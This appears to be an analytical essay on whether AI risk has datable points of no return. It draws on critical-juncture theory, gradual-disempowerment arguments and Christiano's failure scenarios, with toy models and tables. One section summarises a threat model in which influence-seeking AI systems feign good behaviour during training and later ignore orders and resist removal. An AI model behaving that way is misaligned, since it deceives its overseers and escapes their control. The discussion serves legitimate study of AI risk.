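Zack M. Davis made the main criticism of the idea in a review of Kokotajlo's post *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, written for the forum LessWrong's *2020 Review* of old posts. Davis accepts that the time to prevent something is before it happens, but objects to treating the point of no return as a fact about the world, arguing that it exists only relative to a class of interventions.

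Davis illustrates this with a falling ball that somebody wants to catch in a net. A 1-kilogram ball dropped from rest gains 9.8 units of momentum (kilogram-metres per second) every second. If the net can stop at most p units, the point of no return comes after p/9.8 seconds. A ball dropped from 44 metres lands after three seconds. A net that can stop 9.8 units must catch it within one second, and a net twice as strong must catch it within two. Everyone can agree on when the ball lands, but the last moment for catching it depends on the net, so nobody can use that moment as an independent fact when deciding how strong a net to buy.

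The same holds for AI. A small research group that works by persuading engineers might lose its influence once the engineers stop listening. A government that can cut the power to a data centre might keep its influence for years longer, until AI systems run in too many places or the country can't manage without them. The point of no return therefore depends on who is acting and what they can realistically do. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that if one counts everything that is physically possible, there is almost never a point of no return, because somebody could always type in the code for a safe AI.

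Davis has a further objection that doesn't depend on the group. Influence over the future has so many causes that it may be lost gradually, with no date that deserves special attention. In Davis's half-joking list, people worried about AI lost some of it when OpenAI was founded, some in 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener did not drop everything to work on alignment, and some even when the ancient Greeks failed to discover natural selection. If everything did go wrong at one identifiable moment, Davis would find that surprising and think it needed an explanation.

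Kokotajlo replied that the definition had always been about a "we", meaning a particular group whose present influence could fall drastically. So even if the group had far more influence five years ago, its point of no return is when it loses most of the influence it still has. The original post also allowed for gradual loss over several years, and for the loss having already begun. Davis thought this was the normal case and that Kokotajlo had treated it as an afterthought. Kokotajlo was willing to label the single date a toy model in any later edition, but doubted that many readers had been misled.

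Davis is right that the point of no return depends on interventions, and Kokotajlo largely agrees. This dependence does little to weaken the career advice, since people choosing a career have some idea of which group they would join and what it could do. The objection that influence is lost gradually is more serious for anyone who wants to date the point of no return, and how serious depends on how quickly influence falls.

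### Two influence curves

Here, a group's influence means how much its best realistic option would raise the chance of a good outcome, compared with doing nothing. The curves below show the share of today's influence that remains after t years.

In the first case, influence decays exponentially with a time constant of five years:

I(t) = e^(−t/5)

The group loses about 18 percent of its remaining influence every year. In the second case, influence follows a logistic curve with a scale of 0.25 years, centred here on year 5:

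I(t) = 1 / (1 + e^((t − 5)/0.25))

The group keeps nearly all of its influence for four years and then loses nearly all of it.

| Influence left | Exponential decay: years from now | Logistic fall: years from now |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5 | 4.45 |
| 50% | 3.5 | 5.00 |
| 20% | 8.0 | 5.35 |
| 10% | 11.5 | 5.55 |

Under exponential decay, the date of the point of no return depends almost entirely on the cutoff. A cutoff at half of today's influence puts it three and a half years away, while a cutoff at a tenth, which is no more mistaken, puts it eight years after that. Under the logistic curve, influence drops from 90 to 10 percent in 2 × ln 9 × 0.25, or about 1.1 years, so people with very different cutoffs would agree on the date to within about a year.

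The exponential and logistic curves also differ in how the date changes when a group recalculates it from its present influence, which is the baseline Kokotajlo uses. Under exponential decay, a group that defines its point of no return as the loss of 80 percent of its current influence is eight years away from it. If the group repeats the calculation three years later, the date is still eight years away. It keeps moving later while the group's influence shrinks, so it is useless as a deadline. Under the logistic curve, repeating the calculation in year 3 gives practically the same calendar date as before.

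The shape of the curve also affects how a group should plan. If a plan takes four years to prepare, the group would have 45 percent of its influence left under exponential decay and 98 percent under the logistic curve. If it takes six years, the figures are 30 percent and 2 percent. Each year of delay under exponential decay removes a similar proportion of the group's remaining influence, so a late start is still worth something. Under the logistic curve, the group loses little by preparing patiently before the steep fall, but finishing a year too late ruins the plan.

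Nobody has measured such a curve for AI, and the five years and the quarter of a year are only illustrations. Whether a point of no return is a useful date is therefore an empirical question, and the answer could differ between Kokotajlo's own examples. If rivals are weeks from releasing an unaligned system, the worried laboratory's influence might collapse within months. Lobbying by a profitable industry or the slow decay of public debate would more likely reduce influence gradually over many years, though a single election or law could still cause a sharp drop.

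Each group can have a clear point of no return even if all the groups together don't. Suppose ten groups have equal and separate influence, and each loses nearly all of it abruptly, one group per year. Their combined influence then falls steadily, by about a tenth of its starting value each year for a decade. Influence can also rise, as researchers learn more or governments start paying attention, and both curves leave that out. Evidence about how fast real opportunities close has to come mostly from history, where political scientists have studied critical junctures, relatively short periods when choices are unusually likely to shape institutions for a long time.

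## Critical junctures in political science

Most research on critical junctures comes from historical institutionalism, a school of political science that explains today's institutions by how people created them and why later generations kept them. Institutions here include laws, public policies, organisations such as trade unions, and whole systems of government. According to Capoccia's *Critical Junctures*, Seymour Martin Lipset and Stein Rokkan were the first to use the idea in this field. They argued in 1967 that differences between Western European party systems went back to three "crucial junctures" in each country's past. *The Critical Juncture Concept's Evolving Capacity to Explain Policy Change* (Hogan, 2019) lists these as the Reformation, the national revolution and the industrial revolution.

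If party systems in the 1960s still depended on the Reformation, something must have preserved its effects for four centuries. Historical institutionalists usually explain this by path dependence, the tendency of early choices to make later departures from them harder. Capoccia and Kelemen (2007), in *The Study of Critical Junctures*, summarise the standard argument that choices in a critical juncture close off alternatives and lead to institutions that reinforce themselves.

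### How early choices become hard to reverse

The economist W. Brian Arthur illustrated the basic mechanism with an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. Each driver does better on the side that most others use. If a small majority forms early on one side, perhaps because a dog ran into the road, more drivers join it until everyone uses that side. Economists call this increasing returns, meaning that the more people choose an option, the more the next person benefits from choosing it. It is also a network effect, because the benefit comes from other people using the same thing.

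Political institutions gain support in a similar way. Steven Levitsky and Victoria Murillo, whose work Capoccia reviews, observe that when rules last and officials enforce them, people invest in skills, technologies and organisations that suit those rules. These investments give people a reason to oppose change. Those with the most to lose become vested interests, often powerful enough to block reform.

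Capoccia and Kelemen think the island example leaves out power. In Europe, governments and armies had much more influence than drivers over which side of the road people used. Paris introduced a keep-right rule in 1794, and Napoleon's conquests then spread the French practice to the Netherlands, Switzerland, Germany, Poland and elsewhere. Capoccia and Kelemen therefore focus on the decisions of influential people, such as political leaders and judges, and pay less attention to the combined effect of many small chance events.

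Early choices can also have lasting effects without locking anything in. *Path dependency and contingency* (2012) quotes the sociologist James Mahoney's distinction between self-reinforcing sequences, in which an institutional pattern forms and then reproduces itself, and reactive sequences, in which each event causes the next. The original institution may no longer exist by the end of a reactive sequence, and restoring it would not undo the later events. *Tradition and Innovation in Critical Juncture Research* (Collier and Munck, 2022) introduces a volume that defends a narrower view, in which a juncture's legacy must reproduce itself.

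### A definition and a measure

Capoccia and Kelemen define a critical juncture as a relatively short period with "a substantially heightened probability that agents' choices will affect the outcome of interest". The period has to be short compared with the process it starts. A ten-year period could be a juncture for an outcome a century later, but not for an outcome one year later. The probability has to be high compared with the periods before and after. During a juncture, the economic, cultural and organisational constraints on powerful people loosen, so they have more options and their choices matter more.

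A critical juncture in this sense is close to a decision point as defined earlier, but the definition also compares influence over time. A group's influence has to rise when the juncture starts and fall when it ends, whereas a point of no return involves only the fall.

Anyone who claims to have found a juncture also has to say which institution it was a juncture for. A crisis may open a country's party system to major change but leave its courts and form of government as they were. A single institution can also go through a juncture while the rest of the country is calm.

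Capoccia and Kelemen judge how critical a juncture was by two things. The probability jump is how much more likely the outcome became, with extra credit if it ended up close to certain. The temporal leverage is how long the effects lasted compared with the juncture itself. They combine the two in a formula:

criticalness = [(P after − P lowest) ÷ (1 − ln P after)] × ln(T after ÷ T juncture)

P lowest is the lowest probability of the outcome just before or during the juncture, and P after is its probability once the juncture is over. T juncture is the length of the juncture, T after is the time from its end to the outcome, and ln is the natural logarithm. If the outcome is certain afterwards, ln P after is 0 and the whole jump in probability counts. If P after is 0.5, the formula divides the jump by about 1.69. Taking the logarithm of the time ratio keeps events from scoring highly just because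 they happened long ago, so a ratio of 1,000 counts only one and a half times as much as a ratio of 100.

Capoccia and Kelemen say that a choice made years ahead, which raises the probability of an outcome from 0.1 to 0.6, could be more critical than one made hours ahead that raises it from 0.9 to 0.95. To put numbers on this, suppose the early choice comes out of a month of negotiations and the outcome follows ten years, or 120 months, later:

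(0.6 − 0.1) ÷ (1 − ln 0.6) = 0.5 ÷ 1.511 = 0.331

0.331 × ln 120 = 0.331 × 4.787 = 1.58

The table compares this with a late choice, and with the same early choice spread over longer periods.

| Case | Probability of the outcome | Length of juncture | Time to outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early choice | 0.10 to 0.60 | 1 month | 10 years | 1.58 |
| Late choice | 0.90 to 0.95 | 1 hour | 10 hours | 0.11 |
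| Early choice, spread out | 0.10 to 0.60 | 1 year | 10 years | 0.76 |
| Early choice, spread out further | 0.10 to 0.60 | 20 years | 10 years | −0.23 |

A negative score means the period was not a critical juncture. In a well-known 1991 book on Latin America, Ruth Berins Collier and David Collier treated periods of nine to 23 years as junctures, but Hogan thinks the longest of these, in Peru, looks like incremental change.

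Capoccia and Kelemen offer the formula as a way to see what rival historians disagree about. They do not expect historians to calculate scores, because nobody can put exact probabilities on the past. They apply the reasoning to the European Union, whose treaties have come to work much like a constitution. One candidate for the decisive moment is the inclusion of Article 177 in the Treaty of Rome, which lets national courts ask the European Court of Justice how to interpret European law. A low-level German customs official suggested the article, and the governments that signed the treaty did not foresee its effects. National judges found that the European court could be an ally in domestic disputes, litigants used the procedure to challenge domestic policies, and the court got a steady supply of cases with which to build its authority. All three then had an interest in keeping the procedure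 going.

The other candidate is a pair of rulings from 1963 and 1964, in which the court held that European law gives individuals rights they can use in national courts and that it overrides conflicting national law. The later system could not have developed without these doctrines, but Capoccia and Kelemen rate the rulings as much less critical than Article 177. The court wanted more authority all along and had plenty of cases, so it could have announced the doctrines a few years later. National courts and governments also took until 1979 to accept them fully, so the supposed juncture lasted sixteen years.

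The ranking is plausible, though it depends on applying the same test to both candidates. If governments had left out Article 177 in the 1950s, they might have added a similar provision in a later treaty. Capoccia and Kelemen do not estimate how likely that was.

### Near misses and counterfactuals

A critical juncture can end without change. Capoccia and Kelemen count near misses as junctures, meaning episodes in which people seriously considered a change, had a real chance of making it and narrowly rejected it. This is why their formula uses the lowest probability during the juncture. Suppose a monarchy has a 90 percent chance of surviving the next decade, a revolt cuts the chance to 30 percent, and the king's concessions bring it back to 90. Comparing the chances before and after would show no effect, even though the concessions raised the chance of survival by 60 percentage points.

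Near misses also help researchers find causes. Someone who studied only the European democracies that collapsed between the world wars could not tell which decisions caused the collapses, because democracies that survived might have made the same decisions. Capoccia's research on the period covers both groups.

Not all scholars count near misses as critical junctures. Hogan requires the change to be significant, swift and enduring, and Collier and Munck say that most scholars have understood junctures as large, rapid and discontinuous changes. These definitions are easier to apply because change leaves more evidence than the mere possibility of change. But they exclude moments when an institution could have changed but didn't, which can matter just as much to the people living through them.

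To find out whether an outcome was open, a researcher has to ask what would have happened if people had chosen differently. Capoccia and Kelemen adopt rules to keep such counterfactuals plausible. The alternative must have been available at the time, and ideally the people in charge considered it and narrowly rejected it. It should also be consistent with theory. The researcher should not trace its consequences too far ahead, because too many other things would also have changed. Within these limits the evidence can be good, since archives may hold as many documents about rejected options as about chosen ones.

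Their model case is the historian Henry Ashby Turner's book on January 1933, the month before Adolf Hitler became German chancellor. Turner identified hardly more than a dozen people whose decisions mattered and asked whether powerful interests behind the scenes had dictated those decisions. Working largely from previously unavailable documents, he concluded that these men had been free to choose. The main alternative, a military regime, was realistic because the army could control public order, many officers disliked Hitler, and the Nazi party was losing votes.

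According to Turner, a return to full democracy was already impossible in January 1933. The month was therefore a juncture for whether the Nazis would rule Germany, but the point of no return for German democracy had come earlier. The twelve years of Nazi rule that followed give the month a time ratio of 144.

Comparing countries can sometimes replace speculation about a choice that politicians rejected, because politicians in another country may have made it. This works less well when the junctures come at different times. For example, a government facing a fascist movement in 1936 knew what had happened in Germany and could act on it.

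### Conditions before and during a juncture

Soifer (2009), in *What is a Critical Juncture?*, distinguishes two kinds of cause. Permissive conditions loosen the constraints on what people can do. Productive conditions push cases towards different outcomes while the constraints are loose. Something must reinforce those outcomes after the juncture closes. In Germany, the social and political crisis would count as a permissive condition, and the decisions of Turner's dozen as productive conditions.

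The distinction helps to explain why a crisis alone is not enough to change an institution. If constraints loosen but nobody organises an alternative, the constraints can return and leave the old institution in place. *The Logic of Critical Event Analysis* draws a similar distinction within a single event, which can both allow an outcome and bring it about.

Dan Slater and Erica Simmons give more weight to what came before the juncture. According to Capoccia, they argue that countries going through the same juncture already differ, and that these differences, which they call critical antecedents, combine with people's choices to produce different results. In the volume that Collier and Munck introduce, James Robinson explains the different economic paths of North America and Spanish America in this way. Besides the colonisers' choices, he points to constitutional monarchy in Britain and absolutism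 in Spain, and to how many indigenous people lived in each region and how their societies worked.

Capoccia agrees that earlier conditions limit the options but doubts that they can always explain the result. The people who would gain from a reform may never organise, or they may try and narrowly fail. Choices can also be decisive when they produce an outcome that none of the groups involved wanted. Stathis Kalyvas found this in the origins of Western Europe's confessional parties, the forerunners of Christian democracy. The Catholic Church and conservative politicians both opposed founding such parties, but the parties grew out of the moves each made against anticlerical liberals. France seemed to have the right conditions too, but no such party emerged there.

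Critical junctures differ in how open the outcome was. Rachel Beatty Riedl and Kenneth Roberts, also in the volume, call a juncture "generative" when contingent choices shape the outcome more than antecedent conditions do, and "activating" when the reverse is true. If antecedent conditions fully determine the outcome, there is no decision point, however dramatic the events look.

### Lasting change in small steps

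Other political scientists think it is misleading to describe institutions as stable for long periods between short openings for change. Mahoney and Thelen (2010), in *Explaining Institutional Change*, describe a continuing struggle for power within institutions and over them. People who lost the original fight keep looking for ways to bend the rules, so an institution can change profoundly without a crisis or founding moment.

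Mahoney, Kathleen Thelen, Wolfgang Streeck and others have described several ways this can happen. In layering, reformers add new rules beside the old ones, such as private pension accounts alongside a state pension, and the additions may eventually outweigh the original. Drift occurs when the rules stay the same while the world changes, as when a legislature leaves a minimum wage fixed while prices rise. Conversion means putting existing rules to a new use, often by reinterpreting them. In displacement, new rules replace old ones, which can happen slowly as people switch to a competing arrangement.

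Critics in this tradition say that juncture theorists make people look powerless in normal times and can explain change only through outside shocks. Capoccia concedes much of this, acknowledging that gradual transformation is common and well documented, and that there is little reason to study an institution's founding in detail if people reshape it all the time. Levitsky and Murillo's work suggests a further limit. Where governments seldom enforce rules, people don't invest in them, so the rules stay easy to overturn and the next political fight soon undoes the result of the last. An AI treaty that nobody enforced would have the same weakness.

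Collier and Munck consider most of the criticism unwarranted. They reply that juncture researchers also study pressures that arise inside institutions, and treat junctures as one kind of change among several. Streeck and Thelen accept that some institutions develop through short openings followed by stability. The remaining disagreement is about when to expect each pattern. Riedl and Roberts think it depends on how strong the institutions are and how much contingent choices matter, while Capoccia says the question still needs better theory.

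Both accounts help explain the European case. The court's doctrines spread through small steps over sixteen years, much as Thelen and Streeck would expect. But the cases that made those steps possible reached the court through a procedure that negotiators had put into a treaty all at once. An account that left out the negotiations would not explain why the court had so many opportunities.

### Slow causes and open choices

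A juncture can occur without an abrupt change in its underlying cause. In David Collier's scheme, set out in the same volume, a juncture can follow either a sudden shock or a cleavage, a basic division in society that may have existed for generations. Thomas Ertman's study of Britain's Reform Act of 1832, which Capoccia discusses, provides an example. Ordinary people and members of the elite had been demanding parliamentary reform since the middle of the eighteenth century, more strongly in economic crises and less strongly in times of prosperity or national emergency. Ertman attributes the reform to political decisions between 1827 and 1835, above all those of Robert Peel and the Duke of Wellington, rather than to a long, continuous build-up of pressure.

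Capoccia and Kelemen are more doubtful about causes that accumulate until they cross a threshold. They call the crossing a tipping point and distinguish it from a critical juncture. Someone might have been able to prevent the outcome at the last moment, but if it had been getting steadily more likely for years, no short period stands out as the one in which choices mattered most. They therefore think explanations with long-term causes will seldom fit their framework.

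That rule makes sense when the slow cause produces the outcome by itself, as when warming melts an ice sheet. In Britain, long-standing demand made reform possible but didn't determine whether or when politicians would act on it. A slow cause can lead to a juncture if it loosens constraints for a limited time and leaves the outcome to people's choices. The smoothness of a trend doesn't indicate whether it will determine the outcome or leave it open. A sudden shock doesn't guarantee a juncture either. Hogan notes that most crises lead to continuity or incremental change.

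Some lasting changes have no critical juncture. If prices rise by 3 percent a year and the legislature never adjusts the minimum wage, the wage loses half its purchasing power in about 23 years. Legislators could make up the loss in any of those years, and no single year matters much more than the next. By the end, though, many businesses will depend on cheap labour and will fight hard against restoring the wage's original purchasing power.

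## Gradual loss of control without a decisive moment

People could lose control of AI gradually, without any one year standing out, much as a minimum wage that legislators never adjust can lose half its value. Part I of Paul Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* (2019) describes a slow decline of this kind, with no obvious turning point, while Part II ends in a sudden breakdown.

### Goals that are easy to measure

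In Part I, Christiano argues that machine learning makes it much easier to pursue goals with quick, measurable results, which widens the existing gap between how well we can pursue those goals and how well we can pursue others. For example, somebody who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Trial and error doesn't work for helping Bob figure out whether Alice would build the kind of society he wants, because no quick result shows whether the help was any good.

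Companies and governments rely on measurable stand-ins for what people want. Suppose a city has 1,000 burglaries a year and victims report 600 of them. Preventing 100 burglaries would cut reports by about 60. Discouraging a third of the victims who report would cut reports by 200 without preventing any burglaries. If the police let an AI system search for whatever lowers reports most, reports will probably fall while burglaries stay the same. Christiano expects the same problem with profit, which automated companies would eventually make by manipulating customers and capturing regulators.

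For a while, people could fix such problems by choosing better measures and banning the worst tricks. As the systems became more complex, people would need AI to fix the problems too, and would have to judge that AI by measurable results. Human reasoning would gradually have less effect on where society was heading. Many people would sense that something was wrong, but Christiano thinks there may be no "discrete point" at which they agree on this. They really would be getting richer for a time, and the trend would look much like ordinary corporate lobbying. A country that held back would fall behind economically and militarily.

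A lack of agreement doesn't prove there was no turning point, since influence could fall steeply in one year and people might understand this only later. But Part I gives a reason to expect a gradual fall, because the damage comes from very many separate systems, each replacing a little human judgement. It also assumes that developers fail to make AI systems that try to do what people intend.

### Why institutions serve people

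*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that solving that technical problem would not be enough, and that people could permanently lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state even if AI capabilities never jumped and no AI systems conspired against them.

Kulveit and colleagues first explain why institutions serve people today. People can vote, strike and choose what to buy, but institutions also need them. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the American economy, and about 60 percent of output has gone to labour for over a century. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. Even a harmful ideology needs living believers to spread it. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence matters more than elections, and that people overlook it because nobody has seen a society without it.

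Kulveit and colleagues' main evidence is the rentier state, a country whose government lives on income such as oil revenue rather than on taxing its citizens' work. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes the same comparison and claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments spend heavily on their citizens while giving them little political power. These two countries still fit the theory rather well, because Kulveit and colleagues expect that people could stay comfortable while they lost influence. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so a government's source of income doesn't determine how it treats people.

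*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2026 forum post, questions whether institutions serve people well enough today for the gradual disempowerment argument to apply. Kulveit and colleagues claim only that institutions are somewhat aligned with what people want and that AI threatens whatever keeps them so. That is enough to predict that things would get worse. The post's criticism is stronger against the proposed remedies. If voters already struggle to correct their governments, a plan that relies on voters will work less well than it appears to.

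### When institutions need people less

Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to more complex work. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could do the complex work too. Wages would then gradually disappear, and consumers would have less and less to spend.

However, labour's share of income can fall while wages rise. If workers' share falls from 60 to 50 percent while output grows from 100 to 150, their earnings rise from 60 to 75. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that labour's share is above the level that would maximise wages in all twelve industrialised economies it examined, so a technology that lowered the share would raise pay. It also warns of political dangers, including to democracy, if workers own little of the capital.

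Whether labour income lasts depends on a race between several rates, which *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) sets out in a growth model. Put simply:

growth of labour income = boost from AI that helps workers + boost from capital and other conditions − rate at which human-only work shrinks

If human-only work shrinks by 10 percent a year and the two boosts add 12 percent, labour income grows by about 2 percent a year. If the decline speeds up to 20 percent, labour income falls by about 8 percent a year. Rising wages in the early years would therefore be weak evidence about later wages. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which wages grow at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

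In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Tom Davidson accepts that wages could disappear but points out that people would still own the capital. AI systems could invest it for them, and governments could tax any income that AI systems kept. Davidson expects a small group to end up with extreme wealth and power, rather than everyone losing control. Kulveit replied in the comments that shareholders depend on the state to enforce their property rights, so their wealth would depend on the state continuing to serve them. When Davidson answered that people already depend on property rights, one of Kulveit's co-authors replied that workers who lose their savings can still earn a living, whereas pensioners who lose their pensions may starve.

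Most people would lose their influence on either account. What remains in dispute is whether the owners of capital would lose theirs as well.

### Competition and the ten firms

AI systems can work without rest, developers can copy them cheaply, and employers pay no payroll tax on them. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that insist on close human oversight to lose business to firms that don't. As employers and students come to expect automation, they invest less in human skills, which makes the switch to AI harder to avoid. Competitive pressure could begin well before AI systems run companies. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, predicts that workers will first compete against teams of people with AI assistants.

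In a simple model, ten firms each decide whether to delegate their main decisions to AI. A firm that delegates gains 2 and reduces the payoff of each of the other nine by 0.5, perhaps by laying off workers who are their customers. If m of the other firms delegate, a firm ends up with 2 − 0.5m by delegating and −0.5m by holding back, so delegating is better by 2 whatever the others do. All ten firms therefore delegate, and each ends up with 2 − (9 × 0.5) = −2.5.

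| Firms that delegate | Result for each firm that delegates | Result for each firm that holds back | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | −0.5 | −2.5 |
| 5 | 0 | −2.5 | −12.5 |
| 9 | −2 | −4.5 | −22.5 |
| 10 | −2.5 | – | −25 |

No single firm's choice is pivotal. If one firm holds back while the rest delegate, it falls from −2.5 to −4.5 and each of the others gains 0.5. A joint rule against delegating would be pivotal, because it would raise every firm from −2.5 to 0. Any fine larger than 2 would enforce it. Without a fine, a partial agreement would be fragile. Six firms that held back together would each get −2, slightly better than −2.5, but any one of them could get 0 by leaving.

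The chance to make such a rule could run out gradually. Suppose the numbers in the table are lasting totals. Suppose also that a firm reversing its delegation must rehire and retrain people, at a cost that starts at zero and grows by 0.5 a year. After five years the cost is 2.5, which equals the firm's entire gain from the rule, so the firms no longer have a reason to agree to it. A government that could impose the rule has a decision point lasting five years, even though no firm ever faces a decisive choice and nothing sudden happens when the five years end.

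The result depends on how much harm delegation does. If each firm's delegation harmed every other firm by only 0.1, all ten would still delegate, each would end up with 1.1, and a ban would make everyone worse off. Delegation breaks even when that harm is 2/9, or about 0.22. Davidson thinks handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be a great improvement, since people are often selfish and incompetent.

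Davidson also thinks the leaders would probably agree on a rule. There are only a few leading AI companies and countries, the same people deal with one another repeatedly, and truthful AI advisers could warn them where they were heading. One *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author replied that there is no obviously right way to share the gains from cooperation, and that some leaders might accept a century of wealth and power even if an AI took over their domain afterwards. In LessWrong's discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, Steve Byrnes proposed a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", which holds that an AI that satisfies the wishes of unwise people won't make them wiser. Leaders who dislike bad news could choose flattering advisers, as many do now.

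Kulveit replied that the people nominally in charge of large institutions often have little control over them. Britain's tax authority, for example, still collects money in the king's name, though the king has almost no say in how the government spends it. Another commenter objected that kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, and James II lost his throne when he tried to reassert royal power. This is a good objection because even a transfer of power that took centuries had several decisive episodes.

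### How losses could reinforce one another

Kulveit and colleagues warn that using one institution to repair another can shift the burden to the second institution. For instance, the state might share out the profits of AI. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has a reason to listen to them, but if citizens live on government payments, the government gains power over them. Companies can also turn economic power into political and cultural power, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

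Things start out fairly well, so Davidson asks why the same links wouldn't keep them that way. If people still have most of the money, they decide which culture sells, and others will copy those whose reading and viewing habits help them flourish. Kulveit answers that culture largely determines what people want, so whoever produces most of it can change what consumers demand. Neither estimates how strong these effects are, though the direction of the feedback depends on their strength.

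People might also fight back. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, a sociological critique, Jedlička (2026) objects that *Gradual Disempowerment* includes only feedback that makes the problem worse and treats the public as onlookers. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers later attacked threshing machines. Hollywood's writers have gone on strike over AI, and many of the workers AI threatens today are skilled professionals who may be better at organising. Jedlička also doubts that Europe, China and the United States would all follow the same path, because their institutions are so different.

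Kulveit and colleagues consider revolt, but expect AI surveillance and automated security forces to make it much harder. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers rarely achieved much for long. Still, Jedlička's criticism weakens the claim that the decline would be smooth. If AI provokes strikes, uprisings and elections fought over automation, a gradual takeoff could contain more decision points than *Gradual Disempowerment* describes.

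Citizens would also keep their formal rights. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, points out that people will still be able to vote and regulate AI, and that governments can redistribute income to those who lose their jobs. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (Sahoo, 2026) argues that people could keep the vote and still lose power, because each decision made without them erodes the expertise they would need to challenge the next one. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* urges governments to tax AI use before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. If that is right, the tax has a deadline much like the one in the ten-firm example.

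Giving everyone a personal AI representative might help, but *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* notes that a company can design its AI systems to work together, while millions of individuals' representatives would pursue different goals and struggle to coordinate.

None of this by itself makes dependence on AI permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses "permanent disempowerment" only for cases in which people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues think the loss could become effectively irreversible, but they leave finding the thresholds to future research. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people might not notice small losses of control until they had already given up their authority. So *Gradual Disempowerment*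 supports the claim that no single choice has to be decisive, but it doesn't establish that a country could turn back at any time.

### A threshold that nobody chooses

Part II of *What failure looks like* does contain a threshold. Christiano worries that training will sometimes produce AI systems that seek influence for themselves. Such a system would behave well in training because good behaviour is a way to gain influence. Testing for good behaviour would then favour the systems best at appearing trustworthy. Christiano doesn't know how common influence-seeking systems would be, but finds it very plausible that they would appear by default.

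At first, AI systems would mostly be useful. Occasionally one would fail badly. For example, an automated company might take its customers' money and disappear. People might not pay for an expensive response without a clear warning, and if they were good at stopping small failures early, they might never see a medium-sized failure that could provide one.

Society would come to depend so heavily on automation that it could no longer recover from a correlated failure, in which many systems fail together. If ten essential services each had an independent 1 percent chance of failing on a given day, the chance of all ten failing that day would be 1 in 10²⁰. If they all ran on AI systems with the same flaw, the chance could be as high as 1 in 100.

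Suppose people could restart the essential services by hand only if at least 40 percent of today's trained staff were still available, and automation removes 5 percent of the original staff each year. After twelve years exactly 40 percent remain, and in the thirteenth year society loses the ability to recover. That year's cut is the same size as every other year's, like the steps in the threshold model described earlier.

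In Christiano's account, passing this point also changes how influence-seeking systems behave, because they now have more to gain from the aftermath of a catastrophe than from continuing to cooperate. A war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack could start the collapse. A few systems would fail, and their failures would spread the damage by pushing other systems into situations they never encountered in training. Afterwards, people would be unable to get rid of the remaining systems. The collapse could also be quiet, with military leaders finding that their automated forces ignored an order and that the systems they would use to respond ignored orders too.

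The loss of the ability to recover is decisive, but nobody chooses it, so it is a point of no return rather than a decision point. Managers cut staff to save money, and whoever starts a war or cyberattack may not know what it will set off. A government that knew roughly where the threshold lay could turn the years before it into a decision point by paying to keep enough people trained. Christiano thinks this would take a large, explicit effort and might be very expensive.

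Unlike Part I, Part II therefore relies on the assumption that some AI systems seek influence and survive attempts to remove them. Without such systems, dependence on automation would still be dangerous, but a society could rebuild more easily after an accident because no AI system would be working against the repairs.

### Slow adoption and repeated correction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect neither a slow loss of control nor a sudden one. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products. They expect the economic and social effects to take decades even if methods improve very quickly.

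The benefits of electric power hardly showed in productivity statistics for nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. Generative AI seemed to spread faster, with 40 percent of American adults using it by August 2024, but they used it for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

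AI adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. The health software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis that did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect an infection. Hospitals learn to be careful from failures like this, and regulators learn from failures too. After the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced new limits, including automatic trading halts.

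On this view, people get many chances to correct their mistakes, so few choices about AI would be decisive. Their ability to make those corrections depends on how quickly AI spreads compared with how quickly institutions respond. Suppose a regulator needs five years to notice a problem and put a rule into effect. If AI takes over 2 percent of the decisions in a field each year, it will have taken over another 10 percent by the time the rule takes effect. At 15 percent a year, it will have taken over another 75 percent.

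The Flash Crash was also easy to learn from, because everybody could see it and regulators kept all their powers. A gradual loss of influence would produce no crash, and might weaken the people who would have to respond. Richard Ngo (2026) observes in *Economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy* that the short-term benefits of efficiency are easy to measure, while what people lose when they come to rely on others is hard to capture in economic terms. Davidson is more hopeful, expecting that people will understand the problem much better once it has begun and so could leave most of the work until then. Waiting is sensible only if people can recognise the problem while they still have the power to act.

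Narayanan and Kapoor have since qualified their confidence about misuse. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson accepted their economic argument but asked whether AI is a normal technology, and argued that its dangers could justify extraordinary government action. Narayanan and Kapoor's reply, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), acknowledges that an attacker doesn't have to wait for companies to reorganise. They still prefer resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, to restrictions on AI models, which they think would gain a few months at most. Their proposals include security testing for hospitals and power grids, and better screening of orders for synthetic biology.

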